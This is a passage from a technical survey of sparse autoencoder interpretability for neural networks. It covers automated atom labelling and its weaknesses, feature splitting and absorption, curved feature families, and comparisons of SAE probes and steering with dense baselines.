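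The choice of units also affected which network seemed more readable. With atoms, participants did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each atom $d$ lined up with a single neuron, using

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt p-\|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt p-1},$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the layer. With four neurons, the atom (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's atoms were spread over more neurons. The body of the paper takes this as a sign of greater superposition, while the abstract that Colin and colleagues published in 2026 says only "potentially more superposed". The weaker wording is right, because a rotated layer would also have a low score without any superposition.

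### Labels written by language models

Nobody can run such experiments on millions of atoms, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They show it the passages that activate an atom most strongly and ask for a short description. A second model, or a second call to the same one, then makes predictions from the description. There are three common ways to score these predictions:

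- In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the atom is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true coefficients. It is the most expensive of the three.
- In detection scoring, the model says which passages contain tokens that activate the atom.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some of its tokens marked, and the model says whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the atom.

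Detection and fuzzing scores are often reported as an AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Templeton and colleagues also used a simpler check for their atoms from Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well an atom's description fit passages that activated it, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean fit). This tests whether the concept is present when the atom is active. It can't detect when an atom misses its concept, so an atom that was active on only one in a hundred mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still get a perfect rating. Templeton and colleagues chose the atoms for this check because their meanings seemed straightforward, and say that these atoms are not representative of the whole dictionary.

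### Readable atoms from random networks

A high score would be reassuring if only trained networks could produce it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on language models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- the model as it was before any training;
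- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original word embeddings kept;
- a control in which the weights were intact but every token got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 atoms from each SAE and to score the labels. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Training the SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

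Random weights preserve some of the structure in a layer's input. If the input is a sparse combination of atoms, $x=Dz$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code over a different dictionary. A given word also starts with the same vector every time, except in the control. An SAE can therefore find an atom for the word "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about papers.

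Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each atom's activity across tokens, which is 0 bits if a single token accounts for all the activity and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as would be expected if atoms there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and most atoms responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had atoms that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

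One of the published examples from an untrained network also shows how a language model can overinterpret an atom. The passages that activated the atom most strongly all contained the word "trainers". The model's description began with "nouns denoting people who train others", although one of the passages was about sports shoes.

Other researchers made much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Atoms that respond to a single token are the easiest to label, because "active on this word" is a simple rule for a judge to apply. These atoms raise the average score without showing what the network has learned. The discussion also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the atoms responded to a single token, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for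 the rest.

The reply accepts the result but disputes its implications. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average score is not enough to prove that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra. A better report would give separate scores for atoms that respond to one token and atoms that respond to many, alongside the same scores for a randomised network.

### Dictionaries with random parts

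Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B. The first had fixed random atoms. The second learned its atoms but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had fixed random encoder weights and learned only its thresholds and atoms.

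For each of 200 atoms per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 passages. It then classified 50 passages that activated the atom and 50 random ones that did not. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the version with nearly fixed atoms averaged 0.88. With a random encoder, roughly 30% of the atoms scored above 0.7. The results come from a single run, and the test was easy because the negatives were random passages.

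The result for the nearly fixed atoms is less damaging than it looks, because these atoms still had considerable freedom to learn. By the paper's calculation, the chance that a given feature's direction lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting atoms is below $10^{-315}$, but an atom can be useful without matching a feature that closely. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

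More importantly, a label describes when an atom is active, which the encoder determines. The version with nearly fixed atoms had a fully trainable encoder, so its atoms could become active on meaningful text whatever directions they pointed in. The random encoder is the better control for labels, and it did much worse than the ordinary SAE. It still produced many atoms that seemed readable, perhaps because a random direction with a high threshold selects a small group of similar activations.

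One possible defence of SAEs is that their atoms are meaningful in groups rather than singly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* answers that people label and edit atoms one at a time, so a dictionary that is meaningful only in groups would not support that use. This is a fair reply to anyone who publishes a list of labelled atoms. The paper concludes that the metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but it explicitly does not reject SAEs as a method.

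### One description for many atoms

A label can pass every test described so far and still apply to more than one atom. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed the labels that experts had written for 722 atoms from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the atoms shared their label with at least one other atom. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 atoms. Identifying one of 722 atoms takes 9.5 bits of information, and the label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely atoms.

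The experts often knew more about an atom than they put in its label. In separate notes, they wrote that some of the atoms labeled "plural nouns" were active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages, and that others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical dictionary. The labels come from a project by Marks and colleagues on the mechanisms behind particular behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, so atoms for singular and plural are bound to be over-represented. More than half of the repeated labels also span several layers. A model may well represent the same concept in more than one layer, in which case the atoms should have the same label. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more than the experts' did, but has not tested this.

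Detection scores can't reveal the overlap, because they consider one atom at a time. If two atoms have the same label and are active on the same test passages, their scores must be identical. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each atom $f$ with the $k$ atoms whose activity is most similar to it:

$$S(f)=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big].$$

Here the text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not the similar atom $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge sees only the description of $f$, and $J(t)$ is its estimated probability that $t$ activates $f$. Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology. The description "plural nouns" fits "polynomials" and "enzymes" equally well, so the judge can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", the score should approach 1.

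McCann estimates that the discrimination score, with eight similar atoms and four pairs of texts for each, would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. A much cruder alternative needs no extra computation. It divides an atom's detection score by the number of atoms with the same label, so rewording a label slightly would avoid the penalty. McCann hasn't yet run the discrimination score with a language model as judge, so nobody knows how well today's automatic labels would do.

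### When neurons are good enough

People turned to dictionaries for language models largely because they thought single neurons were unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often compared SAEs with the wrong units, the outputs of a model's feedforward layers, which have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside those layers, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

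They tested how few units could account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model continues a phrase such as "The parents" with either "are" or "is". Let $m$ be how much it prefers the correct verb, measured as a difference between the two words' scores before the final softmax. Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's contribution to $m$, kept the largest contributors, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. They then computed

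$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{kept units})-m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{no units})}.$$

If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.8 with the kept units, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and without them the preference almost disappeared. These results were comparable to those with SAE atoms. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs, and estimating contributions more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

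Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons represented, because a small circuit can still be hard to read. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. From these they selected 23 with particularly meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

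These interventions support the labels more strongly than any score for predicting activity, because each label implied a result that the model's answer could have contradicted. However, the 23 neurons were chosen partly for having good descriptions, so the test doesn't show how readable the other 234 were. Even among the 23, one neuron in the "Dallas" group had a description mainly about Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

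This result is compatible with the experiments of Colin and colleagues. People found single neurons harder to read than atoms in two image networks, while a few hundred neurons were enough to isolate a simple behaviour in a language model. Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and don't depend on a dictionary's random seed. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary method with neurons. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of an explanation's clarity came from the dictionary.

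## Where one atom does not match one concept

An accurate label can still mislead a reader who assumes that the atom covers the whole concept. SAE training rewards accurate reconstructions from few atoms, and using one atom per concept often isn't the most efficient way to get them.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several narrow atoms often replace one broad atom. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an atom for punctuation marks that splits into atoms for commas, periods and question marks. Each new atom may be easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general. The paper also cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the atoms in the larger one represent new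 concepts.

Researchers can detect splitting automatically if they have labelled examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma-2-2B SAEs for atoms that track a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the best single atom, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra atom clearly improved the classifier. One dictionary had separate atoms for lowercase and uppercase L. Such a split does little harm, because a reader who finds both atoms can treat them as one.

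Absorption is harder to notice. The general atom remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover, and more specific atoms activate instead. A small example shows why training produces this. Suppose every animal adds the direction $a$ to the activations and every dog also adds a perpendicular direction $b$, both of length 1. The obvious dictionary has the atoms $a$ and $b$. A dog then has two coefficients of 1, so its ℓ1 penalty is 2.

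If we replace the atom $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, a dog needs only this new atom, with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty falls to about 1.41. The penalty for other animals is still 1, and every reconstruction is still exact. The objective therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" atom is inactive on dogs. A limit on the number of active atoms has the same effect, since a dog now uses one atom instead of two.

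Training can reach this dictionary gradually. If the dog atom points along $b+\varepsilon a$, the animal atom needs a coefficient of only $1-\varepsilon$, and the sparsity penalty for a dog is $(1-\varepsilon)+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. The penalty falls steadily from 2 at $\varepsilon=0$ to 1.62 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\varepsilon=1$.

The saving depends on dogs always being animals. If $b$ sometimes occurred alone, the second dictionary would need a coefficient of −1 on the animal atom to rebuild $b$, and SAE codes usually can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the other two.

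The general atom still had the correct direction, and the encoder caused the gap. In the example, an encoder can keep the animal atom inactive on dogs by taking the inner product with $a-b$, which is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. A reader who inspects only the atom would miss this gap, because the atom's direction matches "animal" perfectly.

In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an atom that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where an atom for that word was active instead. The "short" atom pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine of 0.12, but it was about five times as strong as the main atom usually was. It therefore contributed about as much of that direction as the main atom usually did. Removing the "short" atom strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but this effect disappeared when they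 first removed the atom's "starts with S" component. The model therefore used the first-letter information even though the atom that seemed to represent it was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive atom does not mean the information is absent.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main atoms do not activate at all and one other atom dominates. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, and absorption may be less common among concepts with looser relations.

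Sparsity can also lead a dictionary to merge independent concepts. A single atom for "red triangle" can replace two active atoms, one for "red" and one for "triangle". But covering every combination of ten colours and ten shapes takes 100 merged atoms, compared with 20 separate ones, so this mainly becomes a problem in wide dictionaries.

### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives these effects from a general condition. The analysis assumes an ℓ1 penalty, atoms of length 1 and non-negative coefficients. It also assumes the best possible codes, so it ignores the limits of an SAE's encoder. Unlike the recovery theorems, it makes no assumption about how the data arose.

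Let $z_l(x)$ be the coefficient of atom $l$ on data point $x$, and let $u_l(x)$ be that coefficient divided by its average over all the data. If no small change to the dictionary and codes can lower the loss, then every atom $d_j$ satisfies

$$\big(1-d_j^\top d_l\big)_{l\neq j}\ \in\ \operatorname{conv}\Big\{\big(u_l(x)\big)_{l\neq j}\ :\ z_j(x)=0\Big\},$$

where conv means the set of all weighted averages. In words, take every point at which atom $j$ is off and list how active the other atoms are there. Some weighted average of these lists must equal 1 minus each atom's cosine similarity with atom $j$.

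The dictionary with atoms $a$ and $b$ fails this test. The dog atom is always off when the animal atom is off, so the value can only be 0, but it must be 1 because the atoms are perpendicular. A value of 0 would be correct only if the two atoms were identical. An optimal atom must therefore sometimes be active while any given other atom is off.

The dictionary with absorption passes the test. Suppose that 5% of the data points are dogs and 20% are other animals. The atoms $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine of 0.71, so the required value is 0.29. The dog atom's relative activity ranges from 0 to 20 when the animal atom is off, and the animal atom's relative activity ranges from 0 to 5 when the dog atom is off. Both ranges include 0.29.

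Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by turning a hierarchy into non-overlapping categories. After absorption, the "animal" atom represents only animals that don't have their own atom.

Leaving a concept out of a dictionary can also distort the atoms that remain. Suppose the dictionary has an atom for animals but none for dogs. With the frequencies above, and ignoring the penalty and any bias, the best single atom tilts about 13 degrees from $a$ towards $b$, even though $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. The reconstruction of every cat then includes 0.22 of the dog direction.

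### Opposed pairs and ever wider dictionaries

Dorrell also explains why SAEs learn pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues treated these pairs as an obstacle to identifiability. Sun and colleagues had found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, where each atom in a pair was active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

An SAE can need one atom or two to represent one-dimensional data, depending on its bias. It adds the bias to every reconstruction, so the coefficients only have to cover each point's distance from the bias. If the penalty on the coefficients is small, the best bias is the median, because it minimises the total distance. For the values 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7, a bias of 0 needs only one atom, but the coefficients add up to 15. A bias of 3, the median, needs two opposed atoms, but the coefficients add up to 10. For the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, the median is 0, so one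 atom is enough.

A quantity that is above its minimum more than half the time therefore gets two opposed atoms, each active at most half the time. This matches what Sun and colleagues observed. Anyone who finds an opposed pair should consider whether both atoms represent a single quantity before labeling them separately.

In more dimensions, the same reasoning implies that splitting has no natural stopping point. Whenever two atoms are active on a point, a single atom pointing directly at it would give a lower loss. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary never uses more than one atom per point, and it needs one atom for each direction from the bias in which data lie. Points very close to the bias need no atom. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on a cross-shaped dataset, and it used only four, one for each arm.

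Language-model activations have no such simple shape, so a sufficiently wide dictionary could have an atom for nearly every data point. This would be a local representation in the sense of Hinton and colleagues, with almost no atoms shared between inputs. Current dictionaries are far from this limit. In the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the 34 million atoms never activated across 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in their dictionary of 1 million atoms.

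### Testing the condition on a real SAE

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. On similar text, none of the 14 million pairs of reasonably active atoms violated the condition, nor did any of the larger groups tested. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Pairs violating the condition |
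|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia had no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code had some. For example, one atom responds to foreign words such as "résumé" in English text, where it is almost never active together with an atom for words like "as". In French text the foreign-word atom is active almost everywhere, so the atom for words like "as" is active only when the foreign-word atom is.

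A violation is a clear warning that the dictionary doesn't fit the data, but passing is only weak evidence that it does. Two perpendicular atoms pass if, for each atom, there is at least one token where it is off and the other atom's activation is at least that other atom's average over all tokens, including zeros. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than a constant would have, yet only three pairs failed. A companion test on the reconstruction error did detect the problem, with a value 17 times its limit.

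### Circles and curved families

In the examples so far, every concept was a direction and the objective combined the directions badly. Other concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose replacing the sum of atoms with

$$x=\sum_i V_i f_i(x),$$

where each $V_i$ is a matrix with a few columns and $f_i(x)$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength.

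Any two one-dimensional features could count as one two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be roughly independent, and a set of dog breeds consists of parts that never occur together, so both are reducible. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to two values, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

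An SAE with non-negative codes could reconstruct a circle of radius 1 from four atoms pointing right, left, up and down. But a point halfway between two neighboring atoms would need activations that sum to 1.41, while a single atom pointing at it would need an activation of only 1. Because the sparsity penalty grows with this sum, an SAE tends to learn many atoms around the circle, as Dorrell's argument about rays also implies.

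Engels and colleagues found circular features by grouping atoms with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also intervened on the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that both models use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

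It is less clear whether positions between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

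Seven atoms may describe weekdays well, although a list of atoms doesn't show that they form a circle. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a concept as a circle but did not use the circle to compute.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a wider range of curved families, including colours, temperatures and years. They distinguish three outcomes:

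- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole family.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own part of the family, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping atoms cover the family, and no small group is enough.

Accurate reconstruction provably implies capture if some group of $k$ atoms spans the family's $k$ dimensions, an ideal search produces the codes, and the mutual coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. The classical uniqueness theorem has the same limit. For a three-dimensional family the limit is 0.2, which a dictionary with near-opposite atoms cannot meet.

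Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in practice when they trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the dictionaries needed many more atoms than a family had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. A label for any one of these atoms describes only part of how the model represents a year such as 1987. If several sets of atoms can cover a curve equally well, this may also explain some of the differences between training runs.

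To find the atoms that belong to one family, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly atoms $i$ and $j$ attract or exclude each other once those rates are accounted for. Atoms with strong couplings of either sign probably belong together. Exclusion counts as well as attraction because the atoms of a shattered family exclude one another.

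In a test on nine atoms for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the three families, but cosine similarity between atoms did not. This seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues, who found their circles through cosine similarity. The test was small, and cosine similarity most likely reveals only some families. The couplings also revealed a family that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

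### What the atoms leave unreconstructed

Grouping can only recover structure that the atoms contain, and SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of the error in SAE reconstructions is systematic rather than harmless random noise. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

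Omitted directions would leave an error that a linear function of the activation can predict. In the example with one tilted atom for all animals, the error is the activation minus its projection onto the atom, which is an exact linear function of the activation. The part of the error that no linear function predicts may have a different cause. Searching for better codes with the same atoms reduced that part only very slightly, while using the output of an earlier layer's SAE reduced it more.

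Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones, so widening a dictionary can split its existing concepts further without filling the most important gaps.

### Nested, grouped and subspace dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues address splitting and absorption with nested dictionaries, which they call Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls. Their loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first $m$ atoms:

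$$\sum_{m\in M}\Big\|x-\sum_{j\le m}z_jd_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

For example, $M$ might contain 1 and 2, with "animal" as the first atom. If this atom is active on a dog, the first reconstruction lacks only $b$, for a squared error of 1. If the dog atom has absorbed "animal", the animal atom is inactive and the first reconstruction lacks the whole dog vector, for a squared error of 2. Absorption reduces the ℓ1 norm by only 0.59, so with a penalty weight $\lambda$ it now lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7.

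On artificial data with general and specific features arranged in a tree, the general atoms of an ordinary SAE stopped firing when specific ones were active, while those of the nested SAE kept firing. On Gemma-2-2B, nesting substantially reduced absorption and made the atoms less similar to one another, but reconstruction was slightly worse. Nesting also improved detection and removal of chosen concepts, and these results often held up or improved as the dictionary grew.

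With nesting, the meaning of a specific atom depends on a more general one. The dog atom is now $b$, which represents only what distinguishes dogs from other animals, so it has to be read together with the animal atom. The order of the atoms shows roughly which are more general, but not which general atom a specific one belongs to. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries with explicit gates between parent and child atoms, which could make these links visible.

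Nesting leaves other problems unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same general atoms will appear across training runs or sparsity levels. Bhalla and colleagues also included nested SAEs among the five types they tested on curved families.

Grouped dictionaries penalize several atoms together, using the Euclidean norm of their coefficients. GroupSC applied a similar penalty to one atom's coefficients across similar image patches. If the atoms in each group are also perpendicular, each group corresponds to one matrix $V_i$, the basic unit of a subspace dictionary. Chanin and colleagues suggested group penalties as a possible remedy for absorption but did not test them.

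If two perpendicular atoms form a group and their coefficients can be positive or negative, the penalty is exactly 1 at every point on a circle of radius 1. Adding more atoms around the circle would not reduce the penalty, so two atoms can replace seven. If "animal" and "dog" share a group, the penalty for a dog is 1.41 whether the atoms are $a$ and $b$ or any rotation of them, so the incentive for absorption disappears too.

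When the penalty applies to a group of atoms, it no longer selects any particular pair within the group. The designer also has to choose the size of each group, and unrelated concepts may end up in the same one. To interpret a group, a reader has to plot examples across the whole subspace its atoms span, because a label for a single atom may be meaningless.

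## Using atoms to predict and change a network's behaviour

A dictionary that splits some concepts and misses others may still be good enough for a practical job. Two jobs have results that researchers can measure: predicting something about an input from the network's activations, and changing what the network does. In both, an atom competes with a dense direction, which is a single vector that researchers compute from labelled examples without a dictionary. The simplest is the difference of means,

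$$v=\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{concept present})-\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{concept absent}),$$

where $h$ is the activation.

### Probes on activations and on codes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activation $h$ as input. It is usually a logistic regression, which learns one weight per dimension and turns the weighted sum into a probability. An SAE probe takes the code $z$ as input instead. The encoder computes $z$ from $h$ alone, so $z$ can't contain information that $h$ lacks. A concept could still be easier to learn from $z$, especially with few examples, if one atom already matches it.

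Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They took the activation at the last token of each text, mostly from the language model Gemma-2-9B, and encoded it with public SAEs. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. For comparison, they trained five methods on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

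With so many tasks and methods, some SAE probe is bound to score best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved scores on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly.

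The researchers had expected atoms to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For example, one atom detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French sentences because the atom was inactive on the French phrase.

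One possible reason is that SAE training minimises reconstruction error, which doesn't determine what information a probe can still recover. For example, if one direction encodes whether a text is toxic and another with equal variance encodes whether it is in French, losing either causes the same error, but only losing the first matters for detecting toxic text. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions with equal error and equally sparse codes can preserve different linear readouts. Adding a penalty for changes in these readouts reduced those changes by about 11% on GPT-2 Small, without making the reconstruction worse. But in the one pair of Pythia SAEs that Deshpande compared, the penalty did not improve probes that used only a few atoms.

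### Why another study favoured atoms

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got better results from atoms. They summed each atom's coefficients over all the tokens in a text, recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the values for all the atoms in the dictionary. Their tasks included detecting harmful prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and toxic comments in five languages.

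This method often beat both weighted word counts and a probe on raw activations. In one set of toxicity experiments, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe. In transfers between languages, the atoms reached the highest scores, but their results varied more.

The comparison was uneven because the SAE classifier used every token, while the other probe used only the last one. If a comment begins with an insult, the sum over tokens includes it, but a last-token probe can detect the insult only if the model has carried that information forward to the last token.

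Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters on a sample of their own tasks. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the dense probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each atom's largest coefficient anywhere in the text, this share rose to 19.6%. They then gave the dense probes access to all the tokens too, using

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top h_t),\qquad a=\operatorname{softmax}(q^\top h_1,\;q^\top h_2,\ldots).$$

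The softmax turns its inputs into positive weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts $q$ to pick out the tokens that matter and $v$ to read the concept from them. When this option was available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

A weak baseline may also explain why Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their dense probe used the largest value of each activation dimension across the text. That is a sensible way to summarise atoms, but single dimensions of the residual stream have no special meaning, so their largest values are not very informative.

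Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to the use of all tokens, since both studies examined it. The studies also used different tasks, classifiers and ways of selecting atoms. For example, toxicity takes many forms, so a classifier that can use every atom may have an advantage over one limited to 128. A fair test would vary these choices one at a time. Until someone does that, a dense probe that can read every token is the better starting point for a known target, because it needs no dictionary and usually does at least as well.

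### Editing an atom and keeping the rest

To change a network's behaviour through a dictionary, one changes some coefficients, so that the code $z$ becomes $z'$, and passes the result to the next layer. The original reconstruction $Dz$ leaves an error $e=h-Dz$, which the edited activation should keep:

$$h'=Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z).$$

Suppose the activation is (1, 2) and the dictionary has only the atom (1, 0). The atom's coefficient is 1 and the reconstruction error is (0, 2). If the rest of the network adds the first entry to three times the second, it returns 7. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 3 while keeping the error fixed gives the activation (3, 2) and an output of 9, so the edit raises the output by 2.

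Without the error, the activation is (3, 0) and the output is 3. The edit now seems to lower the output by 4, when it actually raises it. A null edit, which encodes and decodes the activation without changing the code, would show that reconstruction alone lowers the output from 7 to 1.

Keeping the error does not guarantee that the network could have produced the edited activation on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest further controls, such as adding a random vector of the same length and using naturally occurring coefficients.

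Changing only atom $j$'s coefficient from $z_j$ to $z'_j$ adds $(z'_j-z_j)\,d_j$ to the activation. Steering with a dense direction $v$ adds $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The two operations are therefore almost the same, and differ mainly in how one finds the vector.

### Steering benchmarks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these vectors on 500 concepts in two instruction-following Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE atoms, so every concept had an atom that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods learned from 144 synthetic texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

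For detection, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts. Some of the negative examples were difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

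| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
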